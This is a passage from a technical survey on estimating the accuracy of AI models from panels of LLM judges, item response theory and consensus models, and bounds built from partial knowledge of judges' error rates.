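In 2016 Jaffe and colleagues extended their spectral method to judges that fall into groups. Judges in the same group may share errors, but the groups must err independently. The three-judge formulas then work for any three informative judges from three different groups. In the copied-judge example, judges 2 and 3 would form one group. This leaves only two groups, so θ could be anywhere from 0.265 to 0.735. This wide range is correct because the panel contains only two distinct opinions.

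Language models are harder to sort into groups. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* argues that their training data, architectures and prompts overlap in ways that rarely form separate groups. Kohli's results support this. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than the rest (0.44 on average, against 0.39). Hossain and colleagues found that models from the same family shared more errors than other pairs on one dataset and fewer on another.

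Ising models, which come from the physics of magnets, have one term for each judge's tendency to pass answers and another for each pair's tendency to pass the same ones. All these terms can differ between correct and incorrect answers. With three judges, there are 13 unknowns and only 7 facts. It takes at least five judges to have as many facts as unknowns, 31 of each. If the pair terms are the same for correct and incorrect answers, four judges are enough, with 15 of each. Having equal numbers of facts and unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

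The Ising paper tested six language-model judges on three tasks. Its most flexible model identified relevant passages with 90% accuracy, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumes independence. It also did better on toxic comments (79% against 72%) and faulty summaries (68% against 61%). The paper proves that in some cases where every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence keeps misjudging a fixed share of answers however many judges are added, while the best rule's error rate falls to zero. These results are good reasons to use such models to combine verdicts but, as with the spectral method, weaker reasons to trust the estimated error rates.

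**The beta-binomial model.** Some evaluators run one language model many times and treat the runs as separate judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven models, with ten runs per item. On a set balanced between correct and incorrect responses, ten runs gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs would.

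A latent-class model that assumed the runs were independent failed in the same way as in the copied-judge example. Because the runs usually agreed, it estimated that they were usually right. Its estimate of the total error rate (the share of correct answers failed plus the share of incorrect answers passed) was too low in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, by a median of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the share of incorrect answers passed contained the true value.

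Zhang and Martinez instead give each item its own chance of passing, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Correct and incorrect items have different average chances, and one extra number describes how strongly runs on the same item are correlated. On the balanced items, this raised the coverage of the same intervals from zero to 90%. The model requires a judge with a positive J and, for almost all parameter values, at least five runs per item. When J was below 0.2, its estimates of θ were wrong by about 34 percentage points on average.

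The runs show only how often each item passes, so in principle any of the items could be the correct ones. The model can separate correct items from incorrect ones only by assuming that the pass rates in each class follow a beta distribution. Even when this assumption is true, the model's estimates are inaccurate if the runs almost always agree. In simulations with ten runs, a correlation of 0.9 and a true total error rate of 25%, it underestimated that rate by about 19 percentage points.

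An anchor is a judge whose errors the analyst can assume are independent of the other judges', such as a person who checks answers by a completely different method. In the melioidosis study, culture served as an anchor for the antibody tests, but its estimated sensitivity still varied by 14 percentage points.

Suppose that judge 1 in the three-judge table is an anchor with a positive J, while judges 2 and 3 may share errors in any way. Judge 1 passed 86.8% of the answers that the other two both passed, and 28.6% of those that they both failed. Each group is a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, so judge 1 must pass at least 86.8% of correct answers and at most 28.6% of incorrect ones. Its overall pass rate of 62% then limits θ to between 0.468 and 0.714. If we also knew from elsewhere that judge 1's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.8, θ would be exactly 0.6, and we could calculate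 the other judges' error rates from the table however much their errors overlap.

### Limiting the overlap from outside the data

If no particular structure is convincing, an analyst can assume only a limit on how much the judges' errors overlap. For three judges, Ameur and colleagues let the three covariances and the third central moment each differ from the independence formulas by up to a chosen amount, Γ. They keep every θ for which some set of positive, possible Js brings all four values within that limit. The resulting set contains only the independence estimate when Γ is zero and widens as Γ increases.

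In a simulated example, a hidden factor affected all three judges' errors. The true θ was 0.525, and the estimate that assumed independent errors was 0.502. When Γ, the limit on dependence, matched the dependence in the simulation, the set of possible θ values ran from 0.413 to 0.597. Halving Γ narrowed the set to 0.457 to 0.547. Both sets contain the true θ, but only the wider one was guaranteed to, because the actual dependence exceeded the smaller limit.

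Outside a simulation, Γ can't come from the same verdicts, because judges who share errors can produce the same table as judges who don't. Ameur and colleagues say it should come from human labels, separate tests in which evaluators alter the material being judged, or a range fixed in advance. If none of these is available, they advise against ranking the models and suggest reporting the independence estimate with a sensitivity curve, which shows how the estimate changes as the assumed overlap grows.

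We can draw such a curve for the three-judge table, again assuming that judge 1 errs independently of the other two. The first column below gives the number of extra shared errors per 100 answers, meaning errors that judges 2 and 3 both make beyond the number independence would predict. The second column applies if these extra errors all fall on correct answers, and the third if they all fall on incorrect ones.

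| Extra shared errors per 100 answers | θ if shared on correct answers | θ if shared on incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.621 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.569 |
| 3 | 0.676 | 0.549 |

Every value of θ here fits the table perfectly. Two extra shared errors per 100 correct answers amount to a correlation of only about 0.1 on those answers, but they change θ by 4.6 percentage points, more than twice the margin of error from sampling 10,000 answers.

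With those two extra shared errors, judge 1's accuracy also rises from 0.86 to 0.90, while judge 2's falls from 0.80 to 0.77 and judge 3's from 0.74 to 0.71. If this is true, the solution that assumes independence overrates the two judges that share errors, underrates judge 1, and underestimates θ. Simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues in 2024 showed the same biases.

### What to do with a panel's verdicts

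An evaluator with four or more judges should test whether the judges' verdicts are consistent with independent errors. A failed test is good evidence that some judges share errors, but the evaluator shouldn't use it to decide which ones. It is better to use knowledge of how the judges work, such as which of them share a base model, a prompt or reference material. Passing the test is only weak reassurance, since the overall checks missed shared errors in a quarter to a third of the 2024 simulations.

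The evaluator should publish a sensitivity curve alongside the estimate and say which judges' errors the curve allows to overlap. If a decision would change within the plausible part of the curve, the verdicts aren't enough to support it, and the evaluator needs labels or bounds that don't assume the judges' errors are independent. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as dependence grew, while labelling a random 10% of cases kept it below 1 point.

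Evaluators also shouldn't count each judge's vote as a separate observation in a significance test. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges compare preferred and rejected responses, and repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from one category of a benchmark. When they treated the 1,000 votes in each sample as independent, they found a significant difference in 79% of the samples. When they treated each pair as one observation, that fell to 52%. Even the second test shows only which responses the panel prefers, not which are better.

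## Item response models, with and without an answer key

The label-free models of the last two sections mostly give a judge one sensitivity for all correct answers and one specificity for all incorrect ones, as if every answer were equally hard to judge. Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, instead gives each test question (an item) its own difficulty and each test taker an ability. Evaluators now use it to score AI models, usually with an answer key. Even with a key, some of its parameters are not identified. Anthropologists have a related model for cases without a key.

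### Ability, difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The general formula has one number for the test taker and three for the item:

chance of success = guessing + (1 − guessing) / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the three-parameter logistic model. The two-parameter model sets guessing to zero. The one-parameter model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, also sets every discrimination to 1, so only difficulty varies between items.

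Without guessing, a test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Discrimination measures how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. The guessing parameter is the chance of success for someone with no ability. The three models might give these results for an item with a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Chance of success at ability −1 | Chance of success at ability 1 |
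|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 27% | 73% |
| Two-parameter, with discrimination 2 | 12% | 88% |
| Three-parameter, with discrimination 2 and guessing 0.25 | 34% | 91% |

### Scales with no natural zero or unit

Graded responses can show, at best, each test taker's chance of success on each item. In the one-parameter model, this chance depends only on ability minus difficulty. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the chances, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary as well, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations also leaves the chances unchanged. More data can't determine the scale, so analysts fix it by convention.

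The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to compare AI models, is a two-parameter model that treats whole benchmarks as items. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two gaps would still be equal if Epoch had chosen different numbers. A model at 165 scores 10% higher than GPT-5, but it would score 30% higher if Epoch had placed the two reference models at 30 and 50, so neither percentage measures how much more capable it is. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the absolute values are meaningless by themselves.

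Changing the scale also leaves predicted scores unchanged. Epoch gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but gives ARC-AGI a much higher discrimination, so which benchmark is easier depends on the model's ability. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) writes the log-odds of success in the two-parameter model as discrimination × ability + easiness. It includes a theorem stating that the responses determine the rank order of the abilities, the discriminations and the easiness values. This is wrong for easiness, which is the log-odds of success at an ability of zero. Suppose two items have discriminations of 1 and 3 and easiness values of 0 and −1. Lowering every ability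 by 1 and raising the easiness values to 1 and 2 leaves every chance of success unchanged, but the second item now has the higher easiness value. The order of the difficulties, defined as the abilities needed for a 50% chance of success, stays the same.

The one-parameter model allows stronger comparisons because its unit is fixed. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, gives each language model a separate ability for each language it is questioned in. The difference between two of these abilities is the difference in log-odds of success on any item, whatever its difficulty. An advantage of 1 would raise a 50% chance of success to 73%, and a 90% chance to 96%.

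Abilities from separate analyses are not on the same scale unless someone links them. Van der Linden and Barrett (2016), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, attribute the need for linking to this lack of identification. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, analysed 6,544 model entries on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, and set the average ability of a reference group to zero in each subject. A model that scores 1 in psychology and 0.5 in algebra is therefore further above the reference group's average in psychology, but isn't necessarily better at psychology than at algebra.

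Even the claim about equal gaps depends on the choice of curve. We can replace each ability and difficulty in the one-parameter model with its exponential, calling these t and d. The chance of success becomes t / (t + d), and every prediction stays the same. But equally spaced abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the change preserves only their order. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, found that capabilities rose linearly over time, but that result depends on the scale it uses. Epoch reports that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI models can complete, so linear progress on the index can correspond to exponential growth in time horizon.

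### Trading guessing against ability

Adding guessing creates a less obvious problem, which Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, found in the case where all items have the same discrimination. If that discrimination is 1, the formula simplifies to

chance of success = (t + guessing × d) / (t + d)

where t is e^ability and d is e^difficulty. Now raise t by some amount for every test taker, and lower both d and guessing × d by the same amount for every item. The changes cancel in the numerator and in the denominator, so every chance of success stays the same.

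A test taker with t = 2 has a (2 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625 chance of success on an item with d = 2 and guessing of 0.25. A shift of 0.4 gives t = 2.4 and d = 1.6, and guessing becomes 0.1 / 1.6 = 0.0625. The chance of success is then (2.4 + 0.1) / 4, which is still 0.625. The table adds a second test taker and a second item.

| | Original | After a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| t for test taker 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
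| t for test taker 2 | 6 | 6.4 |
| d for item 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| d for item 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Guessing on item 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Guessing on item 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Test taker 1's chances on items 1 and 2 | 0.625, 0.467 | 0.625, 0.467 |
| Test taker 2's chances on items 1 and 2 | 0.8125, 0.68 | 0.8125, 0.68 |

Test taker 2 is more able in both columns, and item 2 is harder in both. The order of abilities and the order of difficulties always stay the same, because everyone's t moves by the same amount and so does every item's d. The difficulties themselves change, and the gap between the two abilities shrinks from 1.10 to 0.98. But the order of the items by ease of guessing can change. Item 1 is easier to guess than item 2 in the first column and harder to guess in the second.

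Comparisons between a test taker's ability and an item's difficulty can also change from one column to the other. Test taker 1's ability equals the difficulty of item 1 in the first column and exceeds it in the second. If an evaluator said that a model's ability had "reached the level" of some item, that claim would depend on which column the evaluator chose.

The shift is limited because t must stay positive and guessing can't be negative. In this example the shift can be anything from just above −2 to 0.5, so guessing on item 1 can be anything from 0 to just under 0.625, the weaker test taker's chance of success. We can therefore learn very little about guessing from the responses beyond the obvious fact that nobody succeeds less often than a pure guesser would.

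To remove this freedom, an analyst needs to know how guessable at least one item is. *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter* (San Martín, Rolin and Castro, 2013) proves that fixing one item's difficulty and guessing parameters at zero is enough, provided that at least two test takers have different chances of success. Fixing the difficulty only sets the zero point of the scale, but fixing the guessing parameter requires knowing that the item is almost impossible to guess, such as a question that asks for a ten-digit number. Assuming a guessing value of 0.25 for every item with four options is riskier. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) points out that the true value can be lower if a wrong option is especially tempting.

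### Unidentified parameters and indistinguishable models

Maris and Bechger also describe two imaginary psychometricians, George and Frederick, who analyse the same test. Earlier analysts had assumed that abilities follow a normal distribution and that nobody guesses, but their model predicted more very low scores than the students actually got. George concludes that the weakest students never took the test, so he keeps the one-parameter model and cuts off the lower end of the ability distribution. Frederick concludes that students guess, so he keeps the normal distribution and adds guessing to the model. Both models fit perfectly, and no number of additional responses to the same test could show who is right. Someone analysing a leaderboard that leaves out weak models would face the same choice.

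*On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models* (Noventa, Ye and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two problems. If each test taker's ability is an unknown number, the two columns of the table are different parameter values within one model, so the parameters are unidentified. If abilities come from a distribution, as most software assumes, the shift changes the shape of that distribution, so George and Frederick have different models that are empirically indistinguishable. Requiring a normal distribution would rule out George's account, but that would assume what the two of them disagree about.

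Adding a "don't know" option, as Maris and Bechger suggest, could settle the matter. If the students who choose it are the ones Frederick's model predicted would guess, George would find it hard to explain both sets of results. Until then, the only safe claims are those about the responses themselves. George and Frederick may disagree about whether a student's ability exceeds an item's difficulty, but they agree on the student's chance of getting the item right.

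### The dispute over the three-parameter model

The trade-off above arises only when all items have equal discriminations. Researchers disputed for years whether the full three-parameter model is identified, and Noventa and colleagues review that dispute. In 1980 the psychometrician Frederic Lord took the model to be identified. *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* (San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx, 2015) presented a proof that it isn't, and an *Erratum* later that year corrected one condition of the theorem. In the corrected version, fixing all three parameters for one item identifies the abilities but not the parameters for any other item.

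In 2016 Hao Wu disproved this by showing that the model is identified, up to the choice of zero point and unit, if at least four test takers have different abilities and at least two items have different discriminations. Haruhiko Ogasawara later showed that these conditions are also necessary. Noventa and colleagues conclude that Lord was generally right and that Maris and Bechger had found a special case.

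A short calculation shows why the 2015 theorem fails. Suppose one item is known and implies that three test takers have abilities of 0, 1 and 2. Their chances of success on a second item are 41.5%, 60% and 78.5%.

1. For each test taker, divide 1 by the chance of failure. The results are 1.71, 2.50 and 4.65. According to the model, each equals (1 + e^(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))) / (1 − guessing).
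2. The gaps between these results are 0.79 and 2.15. Because the abilities are one unit apart, the ratio of the gaps, 2.72, equals e^discrimination. The discrimination is therefore 1.
3. With the discrimination known, two of the results are enough to find the other two numbers. The difficulty is 1 and guessing is 0.2.

No other values fit, so the responses do identify the second item's numbers.

Wu's result is less reassuring in practice. Real items rarely have exactly equal discriminations, but Maris and Bechger warn that nearly equal ones can make the best estimates very hard to find. Noventa and colleagues cite a long record of unstable estimates, in which quite different combinations of difficulty, discrimination and guessing produce almost the same curve over the sample's range of abilities.

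### One ability for every task

Ability scores also depend on two assumptions about the test takers. The first is local independence, the item response version of conditional independence. Once we know a test taker's ability, their success on one item doesn't help predict their success on another. Several questions about the same passage could easily violate this, as could questions that leaked into an AI model's training data. The second assumption is that a single number captures ability. In the one- and two-parameter item response models, this means a more able test taker has a better chance on every item, so no AI model could be better at law and worse at chemistry than another.

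*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that a single dimension may suit language models better than it suits people, because the models share the basic training objective of predicting internet text. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) offers some practical support for using one dimension within a benchmark. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues fitted two-parameter item response models to results from 102 language models on six benchmarks. A separate one-dimensional model for each benchmark worked better than either a multidimensional model or a single scale for all six.

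They then used the ability scores to predict how models would rank on a different benchmark of the same capability. With ten random items per benchmark, predictions based on accuracy were off by 20 places on average, and those based on ability scores by 14.1. Choosing items to suit each model's ability reduced the error to 10.1 places. So ability scores can be more useful than accuracy even if the assumptions behind them are only roughly true.

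But a single dimension can miss large differences between models. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One task has 250 yes-or-no questions about who is telling the truth. The model BgGPT was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and on none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma had the opposite results. Their accuracies were 49% and 51%, so they would get nearly the same score on a single ability scale, even though there was no question that both got right.

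To describe such patterns, Luo and colleagues added terms for how well each model does when the correct answer is "Yes", "No", "A" and so on. They also placed models and items on a two-dimensional map, where a model does better on items closer to it. The map improved predictions of withheld responses in all ten of their tests, even after they accounted for each model's results on every combination of task and correct answer, so one number per model is not enough for this benchmark.

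Rankings also depend on which of the fitted model's terms the score includes. A small Phi-3 model and a much larger DeepSeek model got 3,253 and 3,239 items right, although on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. Phi-3 ranked 396th and DeepSeek 344th when the score included the correct-answer terms, but 814th and 97th when it left them out.

Neither ranking is correct in itself, so an evaluator has to decide which kind of performance matters. The adjustment behind the second ranking does not necessarily remove a bias. Luo and colleagues tested a similar adjustment on 17 models and compared the results with a reference ranking from a method that scores the full text of each option instead of its letter. The adjustment lowered the rank correlation with this reference from 0.98 to 0.88.

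Takayama and Shimizu found that estimated ability also depends on how responses are recorded. They had two sets of results for 22 models on the same MMLU questions. One recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its chosen answer was right. The second set tended to give higher ability estimates on the same scale. In some subjects, ability explained little about the responses. Of the 270 high school mathematics items, 121 had an estimated discrimination of zero, which means that more able models were no more likely to get them right. Such an item has no identifiable difficulty, since no ability corresponds to a 50% chance.

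Epoch's index measures capability on a single dimension, so a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, according to the index's FAQ. A single dimension fits even less well when humans are included. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It uses four abilities instead of one.

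### Finding wrong keys

When their assumptions roughly hold, item response models can expose mistakes in the answer key. If the key is right, more able models should do better on every item, so models that get one item right should be more likely to get the others right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that under the one-parameter model the correlation between any two items is positive. If an item has only two options, a wrong key reverses every grade on it, and its correlations with the other items become negative.

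Land and Bikel looked for such reversals in the responses of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They used a four-parameter item response model, which adds a ceiling, the chance that an extremely able model matches the key. They fitted it to each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. If the second fit is better, more able models are less likely to give the key's answer, which suggests that the key is wrong.

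Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten most able models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%. Most of the signal therefore comes from disagreement among strong models, and the item response model makes better use of it. Of all the items where the second version fitted better, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others.

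These percentages call for some caution, because GPT-5.4 decided whether a key was wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, their answers will all differ from a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may make the same mistake and judge the key wrong. Land and Bikel did find clear errors when they inspected flagged items themselves. In one, the answer that the key marked as better advised that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. The method is good for choosing which items a person should check, but using it to correct a key automatically is risky.

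Land and Bikel also used the flagged items to test reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, while other reward models agreed with 38%. This may be because it was trained on the benchmark data or because its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the responses are not enough to tell which.

Hofmann and colleagues avoided most items with wrong answer keys without looking for them, because their method tends to select items with high discrimination, and items with wrong keys usually have low discrimination. A 100-item test drawn at random from MMLU contained 0.75 wrongly labelled items on average, while their tests contained 0.01.

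All these methods rely on most of the key being right. If every item had two options, reversing the whole key would leave the correlations between items unchanged and give the worst models the highest ability estimates, as in the earlier label swap.

### Agreement without a key

Anthropologists often have no key at all. They ask members of a community about its plants or diseases, get conflicting answers, and want to know both the right answers and who knows most. In 1986 Romney, Weller and Batchelder, in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a model for this problem. It makes three assumptions:

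- Every question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone.
- People's errors are conditionally independent.
- Each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. This chance is the person's competence, D.

Someone who doesn't know an answer guesses, choosing each of the L options with equal probability. If a person's competence D is the probability that they know an answer, their accuracy is D + (1 − D)/L. On a true-or-false test, someone with a competence of 0.6 is right 80% of the time.

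Now take two people with competences D1 and D2. They both know the answer with probability D1 × D2, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer with probability 1/L. So

agreement rate = D1 × D2 + (1 − D1 × D2) / L

Rearranging gives

D1 × D2 = (L × agreement rate − 1) / (L − 1)

The right-hand side is the agreement rate corrected for chance. It is 0 if the two agree only as often as guessers would, and 1 if they always agree. It can be calculated without an answer key, and it equals the product of the two competences.

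One pair of people gives one equation with two unknowns, but three people give three products, one for each pair. Each person's competence can then be calculated in the same way as each judge's J was from three covariances. For example, D1 = √[(D1D2 × D1D3) / D2D3]. On true-or-false questions, competence equals J for a judge whose sensitivity equals their specificity. As with J, the method requires assuming that people do better than guessing.

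Romney and colleagues tested the method on a quiz with a known key. They gave 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions to 41 students. Three of the students, A, B and C, illustrate the calculation. A and B gave the same answer to 27 of the 40 questions, A and C to 25, and B and C to 34. On a true-or-false test, the corrected agreement is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. A's competence is then the square root of 0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70, or 0.35. The table compares this with estimates from larger groups and from the key.

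| Student | From A, B and C alone | From four students | From all 41 students | From the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Three people are enough in theory, but with 40 questions the sampling error is large. The fourth student had a competence of only 0.25 according to the key. If we replace C with this student, the same calculation gives A a competence of 0.84 and B 0.42, which reverses their true order. As with judges, a nearly uninformative member makes the estimates unstable.

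With all 41 students, the competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the key. The model also infers the answers, giving more weight to more competent people, and it got 39 of the 40 right. Its one mistake was on the false statement that the star of *Spartacus* has the last name Burton, which most students marked true. Romney and colleagues report that the inferred probabilities were very close to 0 or 1, so someone without the key would have had little reason to doubt this answer. With only four students, the model got 37 answers right, and the students had split two against two on all three that it got wrong.

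The model also predicts that 9 people with an average competence of 0.7, or 23 with an average of 0.5, are needed to settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. These numbers hold only if errors are independent, which is usually not true of language models.

Differences in difficulty can also break the independence assumption. Suppose three people know the answers to the same half of a true-or-false test and guess the rest. Each has a competence of 0.5. Any two of them agree on 75% of the questions, so their corrected agreement is 0.5, whereas independence would give 0.25. The model would therefore estimate each competence at 0.71, and their accuracy at 85% instead of 75%. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that even fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm. In the students' quiz, the average competence was 0.54 when estimated from agreement and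 0.49 according to the key, a small overestimate, as in the example.

### Checking for a shared key

With three people, the calculation usually returns a set of competences, whether or not a common key exists. Larger groups make it possible to check the model. If it is right, every corrected agreement rate is the product of two people's competences, so a single factor should explain the whole table of rates apart from sampling error. Romney and colleagues look for a first factor that is positive for everyone and several times as large as the second. In the students' quiz, it was five times as large.

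Romney and colleagues applied the check to interviews in which people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases. For whether a disease is contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation among 24 people and the second only 8%. For whether a disease needs a hot or a cold remedy, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first. A single factor didn't account for the answers of the 12 people with positive values either, which counted against the possibility that two groups held different beliefs. They concluded that hot and cold remedies had no common answer key for the model to estimate.

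This check is useful to anyone who collects judgements on questions that may have no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. A failed check is a good reason not to report anyone's "accuracy". Passing the check doesn't show that the shared answers are true, because a widely shared mistake also produces a single strong factor.

In the contagion data, 17 of the 24 people classified polio as not contagious. A key inferred from the group's answers would almost certainly list it that way too, and the other seven would be counted as mistaken, although polio does spread from person to person. This is not a defect for an anthropologist, who wants to describe what the community believes and uses "competence" to mean knowledge of those beliefs. If a panel of language models passes the same check, the inferred key likewise describes what the models have in common, and each model's competence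 measures how closely it follows that key.

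## Bounds from partial knowledge of a judge's error rates

Evaluators can't tell from a panel's agreement whether its shared answers are true, so they need information from outside the verdicts. They often have some, such as a rough estimate, from comparing a judge's verdicts with labels in an earlier project, of how often it passes correct answers and fails incorrect ones. Even a rough estimate limits the possible values of θ, whether or not the judges err independently.

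### Exact error rates

Suppose an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. The pass rate equals (1 − specificity) + θ × J, so subtracting 1 − specificity and dividing by J gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating disease prevalence from a screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes applying it to language-model judges and estimating the two rates from a labelled sample.

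Judge 1 in the three-judge table passed 62% of the answers. If its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8, then θ = (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6. The three-judge formulas gave the same answer, but they required two more judges and independent errors. The raw pass rate was close to θ because judge 1 failed 600 correct answers and passed 800 incorrect ones, so its mistakes nearly cancelled out.

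Errors in the assumed rates cause errors in θ, which are larger when J is small. If judge 1's specificity were really 0.75, θ would be 0.57 instead of 0.60. A weak judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55 would pass 51% of the same answers. An evaluator who took its specificity to be 0.50 would estimate θ at 0.2 instead of 0.6. Fiedler (2026) therefore recommends publishing J, with a confidence interval, next to any corrected estimate (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*).

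### Minimum rates

Evaluators can often justify minimum values for a judge's sensitivity and specificity, but rarely exact ones. Suppose we know only that judge 1's sensitivity is at least 0.85 and its specificity is at least 0.75.

1. Judge 1 passes at least 85% of the correct answers, so these passes alone make up at least 0.85 × θ of all answers. They can't exceed the 62% that it passed, so θ is at most 0.62 / 0.85 = 0.729.
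2. Judge 1 passes at most all of the correct answers and 25% of the incorrect ones, so 0.62 is at most θ + 0.25 × (1 − θ). Therefore θ is at least 0.37 / 0.75 = 0.493.

Both ends of the interval are attainable. θ is 0.729 if judge 1 has a sensitivity of exactly 0.85 and never passes an incorrect answer, and 0.493 if judge 1 has a specificity of exactly 0.75 and never fails a correct one. Knowing an upper limit below 1 for either rate would narrow the interval.

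| Assumption about judge 1 | Possible values of θ |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| Sensitivity and specificity both at least 0.7 | 0.457 to 0.886 |
| Sensitivity at least 0.85, specificity at least 0.75 | 0.493 to 0.729 |
| Sensitivity 0.85 to 0.95, specificity 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.529 to 0.671 |
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.8 | 0.6 |

### Precision and credibility

The table illustrates Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility. Every row uses the same 62% pass rate from the verdicts, so all the extra precision comes from the assumptions, and a reader who sees only "θ = 0.6" can't tell this.

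People who disagree about a judge's exact error rates can still agree on a wide interval. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls the set of values under the weaker assumptions a "domain of consensus", because any further assumption can only narrow it. Two evaluators may disagree about whether judge 1's sensitivity is 0.86 or 0.94, but if both accept the minimums, both must accept that θ lies between 0.493 and 0.729.

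The case for point estimates is that someone often has to make a decision. Suppose a company must choose between this model and a contractor who is right 60% of the time. The interval includes 0.6, so it can't show which is better. One common rule, minimax regret, is to pick the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Choosing the model could lose up to 10.7 percentage points of accuracy (if θ is 0.493), and choosing the contractor could lose up to 12.9 (if θ is 0.729), so under this rule the company would choose the model. It would make the same choice if it used the interval's midpoint, 0.611, as its estimate.

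A decision may need a single number, or a rule that amounts to one, but the company doesn't have to present that number as known. It can publish the interval and the rule it used, so that readers with different priorities can apply a different rule.

A second argument for point estimates is that a slightly biased estimate can be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased but noisy one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses this idea. Its method uses a small set of answers that both people and a judge have graded, and a much larger set that only the judge has graded. It finds the θ, sensitivity and false-pass rate that make all these verdicts most probable, while keeping the judge's two rates within stated ranges. By default, these ranges are 75% credible intervals from the labelled set, so more labels narrow them.

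In the paper's tests, the ranges reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were few. But the ranges are not safe limits, because if each has a 75% chance of containing the true rate, there is about a 44% chance that at least one of the two misses. The method therefore adds some bias in exchange for less noise. That tradeoff is reasonable for someone who wants the best single guess, but anyone who needs a guarantee should use wider ranges and report the whole interval for θ.

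### Scores, events and the linear program

The bounds for judge 1 used only one judge. Chen and colleagues extend them to any score, meaning a rule that turns an answer's pattern of verdicts into a number from 0 to 1. The score could be one judge's verdict, the share of judges who passed the answer, or a weighted vote. The evaluator needs outside evidence for two minimums: a, the lowest plausible average score of the correct answers, and b, the lowest plausible average of 1 − score for the incorrect answers. Then

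(average score + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ average score / a

If the score is judge 1's verdict, a is the minimum sensitivity, b is the minimum specificity, and the formula gives the earlier interval.

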